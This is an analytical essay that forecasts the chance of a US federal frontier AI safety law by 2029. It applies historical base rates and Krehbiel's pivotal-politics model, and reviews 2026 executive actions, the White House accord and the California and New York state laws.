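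The privacy bills failed largely over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, especially California's. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring the 2022 bill to the floor in the form the committee had approved. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. It passed the Senate with 91 votes, but House Republican leaders had free-speech objections and never scheduled a vote. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, but that third attempt is not scored here because the current Congress has not ended.

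Congress eventually acted on three of the five subjects, or 60% (finance, chemicals and stablecoins, but not privacy or children's safety). That rate overstates the odds for AI, because the estimate covers a single Congress and most of these subjects needed several. Sponsors offered chemical reform in six Congresses in a row and stablecoin rules in three, while financial reform needed only one. Privacy and children's safety have each failed in at least two. That makes three successes in 14 attempts, or 21%. The success rate was one in seven under divided government and two in seven under single-party control.

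These rates depend on which bills are counted. The early chemical bills had only Democratic support and no real prospect of passing. Counting chemical bills only from the first bipartisan one, in 2013, raises the overall rate from 21% to 30%, while counting this Congress's attempts on AI and children's safety as failures would lower it to 19%. The six measures are also ones that people remember, so the list leaves out forgotten bills that failed and uncontroversial ones that passed.

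The Congress of 2007–08 is a useful check, since it too had a Democratic House and Senate facing a Republican President in his last two years. After a wave of recalls of toys containing lead, it passed a major product safety law by 424–1 in the House and 89–3 in the Senate, and President Bush signed it. In the same two years, an immigration bill and a climate bill fell well short of 60 votes in the Senate. One of these three bills became law, a higher rate than the one in seven above, though three cases are too few to be strong evidence.

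### A first estimate

| Comparison | Enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All bills, passing alone | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |
| All bills, including hitchhikers | 600 of 10,000 | 6% |
| Majority leaders' priorities, 1985–2024 | 152 of 312 | 49% |
| Prominent issues, 2011–12 (Binder) | – | 29% |
| Prominent issues, 2001–02 (Binder) | – | 66% |
| Major regulatory subjects, eventually | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The same subjects, per Congress | 3 of 14 | 21% |
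| The same, under divided government | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| The same, after one chamber has passed the bill | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The two most relevant rows count regulatory attempts per Congress, at 14% and 21%. Curry and Lee's figures allow a separate estimate. The leaders in their data named about 16 priorities per Congress. The estimate assumes a 30% chance that Democratic leaders make a frontier AI statute a priority, and a 49% chance that a priority leads to a law. It also assumes that half of those laws would be strong enough to pass the four-part test, since majorities so often make concessions. If leaders don't make the statute a priority, the assumed chance is 2%, which is below the rate for all bills because so many of the bills that pass are minor. The result is 0.30 × 0.49 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 9%. Without the discount for weak laws, it is 16%.

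The 30%, the half and the 2% are judgements, and so is the first estimate based on them. That estimate gives a comprehensive statute about a 15% chance of becoming law by 3 January 2029, and it does not yet account for likely votes or the President's position.

The 30% will be the first of these inputs to change. Early in the new Congress, Democratic leaders will give their opening speeches and start to fill the reserved bill numbers. If they assign one to a frontier AI bill, the same calculation gives about 25%, even with the discount for weak laws.

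## Find the votes that decide the outcome

The 15% estimate averages over past bills whose supporters faced very different votes. A few members usually decide whether a bill passes, and political scientists have a standard way of working out who they are. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* set out the method in 1998. It argued that the vote that matters is the one that lets supporters end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than the one that gives them a simple majority. *Revolving Gridlock*, by David Brady and Craig Volden, develops a closely related version. Both books explain why Congress so often leaves in place a policy that most of its members dislike.

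### How the pivot model works

The model covers one issue at a time and places every possible policy on a single line. For frontier AI, one end could stand for no rules and the other for licensing. Each member has a favourite policy on the line and likes other policies less the further they are from it. The status quo, meaning the rules that apply if Congress passes nothing, is also a point on the line.

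Lawmaking then takes four steps, which Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out for students at MIT:

1. The median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone.
2. A pivotal senator decides whether the Senate ends debate.
3. The President signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. Congress can override a veto by two-thirds in each chamber.

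In the model, the median member proposes the bill, although any member of Congress can do so. This is because, if members can freely amend a bill, they will keep moving it towards the median's favourite policy until a filibuster or a veto stops them.

Ranking all 100 senators from the one who wants the most regulation to the one who wants the least shows whose votes are pivotal. A bill that tightens the rules needs 60 votes to end debate. If the 60th senator prefers the bill to the status quo, the 59 ahead will too, so the 60th decides whether a filibuster succeeds. For the same reason, the 67th decides whether the Senate can override a veto of such a bill. For a bill that loosens the rules, the 41st senator decides whether a filibuster succeeds, because the 41 senators who want the most regulation are enough to block it.

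With 56 Democrats in the next Senate, the 60th vote would come from the fourth most willing Republican and the 67th from the eleventh. This assumes that every Democrat wants more regulation than every Republican, which may be wrong for AI.

The model also gives a limit on what each pivotal voter will accept. Suppose a voter's favourite policy is *v* and the status quo *q* is weaker than that. The voter welcomes any bill that lies between *q* and *v*. A bill *b* that goes further than *v* is too strict for this voter, but may still be better than doing nothing. The voter prefers it as long as the overshoot, *b* − *v*, is smaller than the present shortfall, *v* − *q*. Rearranging gives the rule:

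*b* ≤ 2*v* − *q*

A voter is indifferent at exactly 2*v* − *q*, and the usual convention is to count that as a yes. If a senator wants 30 and the status quo is 10, the status quo is 20 points too low, so the senator would accept anything up to 20 points too high, which is 50. The rule assumes that the senator dislikes too much regulation exactly as much as too little. A senator who fears overregulation more would have a limit below 50.

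### A worked example

Suppose that 0 stands for no rules and 100 for full licensing, and that the status quo is 0. The positions below are invented:

- The median senator wants 60.
- The 60th senator wants 30.
- The 67th senator wants 25.
- The President wants 20.

The President would sign any bill up to 2 × 20 − 0 = 40. The 67th senator would vote to override a veto of any bill up to 50, and the 60th would vote to end debate on any bill up to 60. A bill needs the 60th senator plus either the President or the 67th senator, so the strictest law that can pass is 50. The median senator prefers 60, so she proposes 50, and the Senate passes it over the President's veto with exactly 67 votes.

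The House could lower this limit, because a veto override also needs 290 representatives. The example assumes that the 290th most pro-regulation House member wants at least 25. If that member wanted only 22, the House would override vetoes only of bills up to 44, and 44 would become the limit.

The 50 deserves less confidence than the 40 because the model assumes that the 67th senator votes on policy alone. In practice, party loyalty would also influence the Republicans whose votes are needed for an override. For readers who doubt that these Republicans would defy the President, 40 is the better figure.

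The next step is to vary the status quo and keep everyone else in place.

| Status quo | President signs up to | 67th senator accepts up to | 60th senator accepts up to | Strictest possible law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | Nothing stricter | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 25 | Nothing stricter | Nothing stricter | 35 | No change |

Existing rules make new ones harder to pass. When the status quo rises from 0 to 10, the strictest possible law falls from 50 to 40, so the largest possible change shrinks from 50 points to 30. At 25, the 67th senator wants no further change and the President already thinks the rules are too strict, so no bill to tighten them can become law.

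Similarly, if the 41st senator wants 70, the 41 senators who want the most regulation would block any bill that loosened a status quo of 70 or less. The gridlock interval, the range in which no bill can change the rules, would then run from 25 to 70. A status quo of 40 would survive even though the median senator wanted 60.

The President's position matters less than one might expect, because it affects the limit only when the President wants more regulation than the 67th senator. In the first row of the table, a President who wanted no rules would leave the limit at 50, where the 67th senator already sets it. A President who wanted 30 would raise it to 60, but one who wanted more than 30 would raise it no further because of the filibuster.

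### Two refinements from the minimum wage

Brady and Volden illustrate the model with the federal minimum wage. In 1977 a Democratic Congress and President raised it in stages from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. The new wage was then inside the gridlock interval, because liberal senators had the votes to filibuster a cut and supporters of a further rise could not beat a filibuster or Ronald Reagan's veto. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster of a $1.20 increase, seven short of the 60 needed.

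No law changed the minimum wage in those years, but inflation steadily lowered what $3.35 would buy. Eventually the real wage fell out of the gridlock interval, and Congress raised the minimum under George H. W. Bush, a Republican. The politicians who could block a raise had hardly changed, but inflation had moved the status quo away from what they wanted.

Brady and Volden also doubt that the final bill is always the strictest one the pivotal voter will accept. That voter can threaten to block the bill until it moves closer to the policy they prefer, and the majority is often more impatient because it wants to pass something. In the worked example, a 67th senator who bargained this way could bring the law down from 50 to 40, the strictest level the President would sign, and a President who did the same could bring it lower still. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the likely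 result may be much less strict.

### When the majority party controls the agenda

Political parties play no role in Krehbiel's model. In the main rival theory, by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, members of a party tend to win and lose elections together. As Joshua Clinton summarises the argument in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (2007), members therefore give their leaders the power to protect the party's shared reputation by deciding which bills reach the floor and by punishing disloyalty, for example through committee assignments. A leader who uses this power well will never schedule a bill that most of the party would regret.

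In this theory, members amend any bill that reaches the floor until it matches the median member's preferred policy. The majority party's leaders therefore allow a vote only if their own typical member would prefer that policy to the status quo.

Suppose that, on a scale where the status quo is 0, the typical House Republican in the outgoing Congress wants AI rules at 15 and the House median is 35. Republican leaders would block any bill, because a law at 35 would be 20 points from what their typical member wants, while the status quo is only 15 points away. Now suppose the typical Democrat in the new House wants 75 and the new median is 60. Democratic leaders would schedule the same bill. The change of majority would remove this obstacle even if no individual member had changed their mind.

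The two theories can be combined, because leaders can control the schedule and still face filibusters and vetoes. *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies* (Woon and Cook, 2015) compares four versions. The last column applies each one to the worked example, with the typical Democrat at 75 and the typical Republican senator at 15.

| Version | What the majority party does | Strictest law from a status quo of 0 |
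|---|---|---|
| Pivots only | Nothing as a party | 50 |
| Pivots and gatekeeping | Its House leaders can keep a bill off the floor | 50 |
| Pivots and agenda-setting | It alone writes the bill, and members vote as they like | 50 |
| Party unity | Every member of each party acts like its typical member | 30 |

The first three versions give the same answer because the 67th senator would block any bill that went as far as either the median senator or the majority party wants. If the median senator wanted only 45, the first two versions would produce a law at 45, but the agenda-setting version would still produce one at 50 because the median senator would prefer that to 0.

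Party unity changes the result much more, because the senator to persuade becomes the typical Republican, who ranks about 22nd of 44 and accepts at most 30, instead of the fourth or eleventh most willing. Woon and Cook's *Supporting Information for "Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies"* (2015) notes that studies of recorded votes offer little or no evidence of party discipline this strong. However, a bill with every Democrat and half the Republicans would get 78 Senate votes, close to the 77 that Curry and Lee's average landmark law got. Large majorities can have other causes, since a moderate bill also picks up votes it doesn't need. Still, a forecaster who looks for only four Republican votes is probably looking for too few.

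Theorists disagree about what else parties do. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2013) model a minority party with some power of its own, for instance by letting the leaders of both parties offer members resources in exchange for votes. This makes outcomes more moderate and gridlock more common. In the model of *Contingent Party Pressure and Legislative Gridlock*, an issue's prominence increases gridlock when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and reduces it when control is divided, as it will be from January. That result favours an AI bill, but it comes from a model, not from measurements of what Congress did.

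### Does the model fit the record?

If the model is right, a wider gridlock interval should mean fewer laws, because more existing policies are stuck. Researchers have struggled to find this pattern. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (Gray and Jenkins, 2017) argues that they had been counting the wrong laws. The model concerns disagreements between left and right, but lists of important laws include many on which left and right don't disagree. The paper therefore divides Mayhew's landmark laws into those that involve ideology and those that don't.

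When the gridlock interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological landmark laws, as Krehbiel's pivot model implies, but more non-ideological ones. Gray and Jenkins found that the model explained ideological laws better than theories of party agenda control did.

The model doesn't explain why non-ideological laws should increase. Leaders who cannot pass what their party most wants may spend the time on bills that both parties can support. If so, a wide gridlock interval in 2027–28 could help an AI safety law, provided that members don't see AI regulation as a left-right issue. The classification is a weak point in this evidence, because someone has to decide which laws are ideological and may be tempted to call a law non-ideological because both parties voted for it.

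Clinton set a much harder test. He objected that most studies are circular because they use positions estimated from members' recorded votes to explain which bills pass, while the theories being tested also have implications for which bills come to a vote. If the pivot model were exactly right, the senators at the two ends of the gridlock interval would never split on a bill that passed, since the one who disliked it would have helped to block it. Positions estimated only from votes on bills that passed should therefore put both senators at the same point. Party agenda control has a similar implication for the median member of the House and the median member of its majority party.

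Neither implication held. Clinton examined 11 Senates from 1967 to 1989, and in every one the gap between the two pivotal senators was clearly greater than zero. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.98 standard deviations of all senators' positions. The gap between the two medians in the House was also clearly greater than zero in all 17 Houses from 1967 to 2000, ranging from 0.44 to 0.79. He concluded that neither theory had much support.

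Across the 11 Senates, between 1% and 28% of the successful votes had their dividing line between the two pivots, where the model allows none. The share was below 6% in five of those Senates. Clinton accepted that perfection may be an unreasonable standard for such simple theories, and the estimates also assume that one line can describe every issue. The rule is still useful to a forecaster, because bills broke it at most about a quarter of the time.

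The test uses only bills that passed, so it can detect laws that the model wrongly ruled out but not bills that the pivotal voters would have accepted and Congress never passed. The second kind of error is the more worrying possibility for frontier AI.

The remaining studies compare the models. Chiou and Rothenberg (2003), in *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics*, combined pivots with several kinds of party influence and found most support for party unity. Woon and Cook later challenged the assumption in earlier tests that existing policies are spread evenly along the line in every Congress. Each Congress inherits what the last one left, so if one Congress moves many policies into the gridlock interval, the next has less to do. Woon and Cook rebuilt the models to account for this and found that both pivots and parties matter, though parties matter less than earlier work suggested.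 Parties appeared to control the agenda only on the most prominent legislation.

Which model fits the record better depends on which issues are counted. Woon and Cook scored each model by how probable it made the actual number of laws in the Congresses of 1947–2000, using Binder's lists of issues. On the longest list, which includes minor issues, the pivots-only model scored about 3 or 7 log-likelihood points higher than the agenda-setting model, depending on how they assumed that outside events move existing policies. On the shortest list, which keeps only the most heavily covered issues, the agenda-setting model scored about 2 or 8 points higher. A lead of 2 points means that one model made the record about seven times as probable as the other did.

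The party-unity model did badly in four Congresses (1963–67 and 1975–79). Democrats had enough senators to defeat filibusters, so the model predicted almost no gridlock, but gridlock still occurred. A model with agenda control but no pivots did even worse on important laws. On Mayhew's list of those laws, a model with House gatekeeping and pivots scored −103, and the same model without pivots scored −135 (lower is worse).

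A frontier safety bill would be prominent, so the best-supported model for it is probably the one that combines pivotal votes with a majority party that sets the agenda. Under that model, Democrats would write the bill and the 60th or 67th senator would limit how strict it could be, which is moderately good news for supporters. However, the studies end in 2000 or 2008, and parties in Congress have grown further apart since.

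### A forecast made with the model

In *Change We Can Believe In* (2009), Jonathan Woon used the theory to make a forecast at the start of Barack Obama's presidency. He took each returning member's position from a standard set of scores, which are based on past recorded votes and run from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). New members had no such record, so he gave each one the score of a randomly chosen member of the same party from the previous Congress. He repeated the draw 2,500 times, found the pivotal voters each time and averaged the results.

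The gridlock interval had run from −0.24 to 0.36 in the last two years of George W. Bush's presidency. Woon estimated that it would run from −0.35 to 0.07 in the new Congress. Policies between 0.07 and 0.36, which had been safe from change, could therefore now move. He forecast that many policies would move in a liberal direction and few or none in a conservative one. He expected most new laws to be moderate or somewhat left of centre, because they would need the vote of a senator such as Arlen Specter, Olympia Snowe or Susan Collins, the three most moderate Republicans. He also expected them to pass with nearly all the Democrats and just enough Republicans.

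This forecast proved fairly accurate. In February 2009 the Senate passed Obama's economic stimulus with only three Republican votes, from Specter, Snowe and Collins. Dodd-Frank also depended on three Republican senators in 2010. Few conservative changes passed, although a May 2009 credit card law included a rider allowing loaded guns in national parks.

Woon had worked out that if Democrats reached 60 Senate seats, the pivotal senator would be Ben Nelson of Nebraska, the most conservative Democrat. They reached 60 after Specter changed parties and Al Franken won a disputed seat in Minnesota. In December 2009 the Senate passed the health care bill without any Republican votes. Nelson was the last holdout, and he won extra Medicaid money for Nebraska as part of the deal. The model correctly identified Nelson but could not predict the Medicaid money, because it leaves out local benefits. Magazinnik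 lists this omission, along with those of parties and interest groups, among the assumptions that could make the model fail.

The forecast did worse on climate change. Federal law put no cap on greenhouse gas emissions, a status quo near the conservative extreme, so change should have been likely. The House passed a cap by 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up a year later without a vote. Senators from coal and oil states in both parties had local reasons to oppose it, which a left–right score doesn't capture well. The forecast could fail in the same way for frontier AI, where the federal status quo also looks extreme and an industry has a great deal to lose.

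Woon's most useful result for 2027 is his estimate of what would have happened if Democrats had made the same Senate gains in 2008 but John McCain had won the presidency. The conservative end of the gridlock interval would have moved only from 0.34 to 0.32. It would have reached 0.27 if Obama had won without any Democratic gains in the Senate. With both, it moved to somewhere between 0.05 and 0.09. A large Democratic gain before 2027 would resemble the McCain case because the President would still be a Republican.

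This is because most of the Republicans who lost their seats in 2008 were moderates who already ranked ahead of the 67th senator. Replacing them with Democrats changed the order among the first 67 but left the 67th roughly where it was. The gap closes by one place only when a party loses a seat held by someone who ranked behind the 67th senator.

The election may not have made a veto easier to override, even though Republicans went from 53 Senate seats to 44. If every Democrat votes to override, the 67th vote would have come from the 20th most willing Republican before the election and would come from the 11th from January, but these could be the same person. The election helped if several of the nine lost seats belonged to firm opponents of AI regulation, but not if all nine belonged to Republicans who were relatively open to it.

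### From a ceiling to a probability

The model gives a forecaster a short list of people to watch, a limit on how strict a bill can be, and a way to work out who gains influence when a seat or the status quo changes. It doesn't give a probability by itself, because it treats every position as known and assumes that Congress makes every change its members would accept.

The first difficulty is estimating legislators' positions. Woon could use years of recorded votes on hundreds of subjects, but Congress has held few recorded votes on frontier AI. General ideological scores may be a poor substitute, since Hawley, a conservative Republican, has sponsored one of the strongest bills.

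Legislators may also vote against a proposal that is closer to their ideal than the status quo. In research by Anderson, Butler and Harbridge, more than a quarter said they would do so. Republicans, members of the majority party and those who feared that voters would punish compromise were the most likely to hold out. If the 67th senator in the worked example held out, the limit would drop from 50 to 40, the most that the President would sign.

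A crisis can make gridlocked policies easier to change. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin (2016) point out that Congress still passes several hundred laws every two years, which is odd if policies get stuck for good once they enter the gridlock interval. They argue that as the world changes, old policies work less well for everyone, whatever their politics. For example, they describe how early traffic rules failed to prevent an epidemic of deaths once cars filled the cities. Everyone agreed that something had to change, though the new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians.

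In their model, this shared loss can open any policy to change, even one in the middle of the interval, and it gives the bill's writer extra leverage. In the worked example, if everyone came to see the status quo as 10 points worse than before, each voter's limit would become 2*v* − *q* + 10. The strictest possible law would rise from 50 to 60, and a status quo of 25, which nobody could tighten before, could move as far as 35. Callander and Martin also find that a sudden crisis brings a quick response, while slow deterioration can continue for a long time if some policymakers notice it before others do. A single AI disaster would therefore be more likely to produce a law than a gradual increase in risk, even if the total harm were the same.

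The model can produce forecasts if its positions are ranges instead of points. Suppose the weakest bill that could pass the four-part test sits at 30 on the line. Suppose also that the 60th senator's favourite policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50, and the 67th senator's anywhere from 0 to 40. These ranges are invented. The 60th senator decides the outcome if the President supports the bill. If he vetoes it, the 67th decides, assuming the House is no harder to persuade. The table shows the chance that the deciding senator would accept the bill.

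| Status quo | President supports the bill | President vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | 63% | 38% |

For example, with a status quo of 0, a bill at 30 needs a senator who wants at least 15. About 63% of the range from 0 to 40 is at or above 15.

These figures are far higher than the 15% estimate because they cover only the chance that enough members would prefer the bill to nothing. To pass, the bill would also need leaders to schedule it, members who don't hold out for more, and enough time. A one-in-four chance that the deciding senator refuses an acceptable bill would alone cut the 63% in the top row to 47%. The model therefore gives no reason yet to raise or lower the 15% estimate.

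The estimate is most sensitive to the President's support and to regulation already in place. In this example, losing that support lowers the estimate by 25 percentage points, and each 10 points of existing regulation lowers it by about 12.

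## Establish the present rules and what the President would sign

The worked example started from a status quo of 0, or no rules at all, which is too low. No federal statute regulates the safety of frontier models, but the largest developers already have duties under state law, have made promises to the President and show models to the government before release. In June 2026 they also learned that the Commerce Department could cut off a model overnight.

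### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) printed most of the text. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
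- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

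The accord is not legally binding (Trump called it "morally binding") and has no regulator or penalties, so it would fail three of the four conditions for a comprehensive statute. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. But its auditor has much the same job as the annual auditor under the July FRONTIER Act, checking only whether a company follows its own safety rules.

### Reviews before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their new models before public release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide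 which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so the procedure was voluntary from the start. It has been hard to judge from outside because the government has kept private the framework that companies and officials settled at a White House meeting on 4 August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework.

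### The June export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

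The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence when its product might otherwise reach foreign military-intelligence services. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

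The letter's legality is doubtful. An export normally means sending something abroad or revealing controlled technology to a foreigner, while someone who uses a chatbot receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concluded that treating those answers as a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power today.

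A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The lawsuit may therefore end without a ruling on whether Commerce had the authority to impose the controls, and nothing obvious prevents the department from sending another such letter.

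The episode also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. While the controls were in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI did so.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

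- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

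New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote it to follow California's law, so its duties are similar, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires an outside audit or lets the state stop a dangerous model. But both have binding duties and penalties, and New York's RAISE Act also has a regulator, so a federal copy of it would meet the test for a comprehensive statute. Every leading American developer does business in both states, so the laws have nearly national reach.

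### Which rules could disappear

| Rule | Does it bind companies? | Who can end it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Any signatory, for itself | No end date |
| Reviews before release | No | The President, or a company that stops taking part | No end date |
| June export controls | Yes, while in force | Commerce, or a court | Ended 30 June 2026 |
| SB 53 | Yes | California's legislature, a court, or Congress by preemption | No end date |
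| RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | New York's legislature, a court, or Congress by preemption | No end date |

The next President could drop all the federal arrangements on 20 January 2029, but only a legislature or a court could undo the state laws. Trump can press states to retreat, as he did with an order in December 2025, but he cannot repeal their laws. Six months after that order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

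### Moving the starting point from 0 to 20

In my judgement, the present rules score about 20 on the earlier scale, where the weakest comprehensive statute scores 30. The state laws would score close to 30 if they were federal, but only two states have them, and one has yet to start enforcing its law. The federal promises add something, though less than a binding rule would.

In the example, a President at 20 already has what he wants, so Congress would have to override his veto to pass any stricter bill. The strictest possible law therefore falls from 50 to 30, which is both the most the 67th senator accepts and the weakest law that passes the test. That senator is indifferent between a law at 30 and the present rules, so even a slight preference for leaving things alone would defeat it.

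If members of Congress ignore the companies' voluntary promises and count the status quo as 10, the limit is 40. A senator who thinks the companies will keep their word has less reason to vote for a law than one who doesn't.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that in mid-September some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards. Two weeks later Johnson appeared with Trump to promote the accord. There is no proof that the accord replaced a bill, but it gave Republicans something to cite just before an election.

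### Why executive action might make a law easier

The opposite argument is that once companies have hired auditors and written frameworks, a law requiring both would cost them little and impose the same burden on rivals that did not sign the accord. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The 2016 chemical reform likewise followed a spread of state rules.

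Congress may also want to limit what a President can do alone. Six days after the June letter, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for his legal authority, evidence and standards for restoring access, according to a release from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both sponsored the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. The bill limits emergency orders in ways the June letter was not limited, so it looks at least partly like a response to the letter.

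The model can represent this second argument if we treat the status quo as uncertain. Suppose senators think the rules are equally likely to end up at 0 or 40, because a President could abandon oversight or impose another sudden block. The average is still 20. The 67th senator, who wants 25, would be 25 points from her preferred policy in one case and 15 in the other, or 20 on average. She would therefore accept any law with a certain outcome within 20 points of 25, so up to 45.

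| Status quo | President signs up to | 67th senator accepts up to | 60th senator accepts up to | Strictest possible law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 20, certain | Nothing stricter | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 or 30, equally likely | Nothing stricter | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| 0 or 40, equally likely | Nothing stricter | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The President's column doesn't change because he controls the federal rules and expects to get what he wants. Unpredictable executive action therefore helps a bill survive his veto without making him more likely to sign it. The June controls are the best evidence that the rules are unpredictable, but they lasted 18 days, and the four House members who asked questions are far fewer than the 67 senators needed to override a veto. The row with 10 or 30 seems closer to most senators' current view. Another sudden shutdown could move them towards the last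 row.

### What Trump and his advisers have said

Trump's statements point away from a safety statute without ruling one out. Asked about AI safety on the day of the accord, he told Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, that "there should be tremendous self-regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, treated the accord as having achieved its goal, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

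Vice President Vance has been more open to a law, though he is suspicious of the companies asking for one. In September he compared their requests to a "Trojan horse". He also said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulations so that they would last (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026).

The administration wants some AI legislation. In March it sent Congress recommendations in seven areas, and *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) identifies preemption, child safety and infrastructure as likely priorities. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration offered to support online safety bills in return for blocking state AI laws. This offer is the best clue to what Trump would sign. He cannot override state law by himself,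 so a bill that did it could be worth signing even if its federal duties were stricter than he liked. The model's single line leaves out this kind of trade.

### Vetoes and late changes of mind

Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him on one, the defence bill of December 2020. He rejected it partly because it did not repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, so Republicans will defy him over technology when the bill matters enough to them.

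Republicans were less willing to override Trump in January 2026, after he vetoed a Colorado water pipeline bill that had passed both chambers without opposition. The House voted 248 to 177 to override, short of the two-thirds required. About 35 Republicans voted against him, which would be enough for an override in the next House if every Democrat joined them. But defying a President over a local pipeline carries little political risk, and an override would still need eleven Republican votes in the Senate.

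More often he has intervened before a bill reached him. In late 2025 the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and negotiators left it out of the defence bill. He has also held up his own policies. In May 2026 he abruptly postponed a nearly finished version of the June order (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). A bill's sponsors should therefore not count on his support until he has signed it.

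His signature would not guarantee enforcement either. He repeatedly delayed enforcing the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A frontier safety law treated the same way would still count as enacted under the four-part test.

Based on this, the next table gives a rough chance that he would sign a comprehensive bill, or let it become law unsigned, if one reached him. All the percentages are judgements.

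| Kind of bill | Example | Chance that a bill reaching him is of this kind | Chance that he lets it become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits, overriding some state laws | July FRONTIER Act | 60% | 60% |
| Stronger federal powers, leaving stricter state laws in place | SAFE AI Act | 35% | 20% |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | 5% | 5% |

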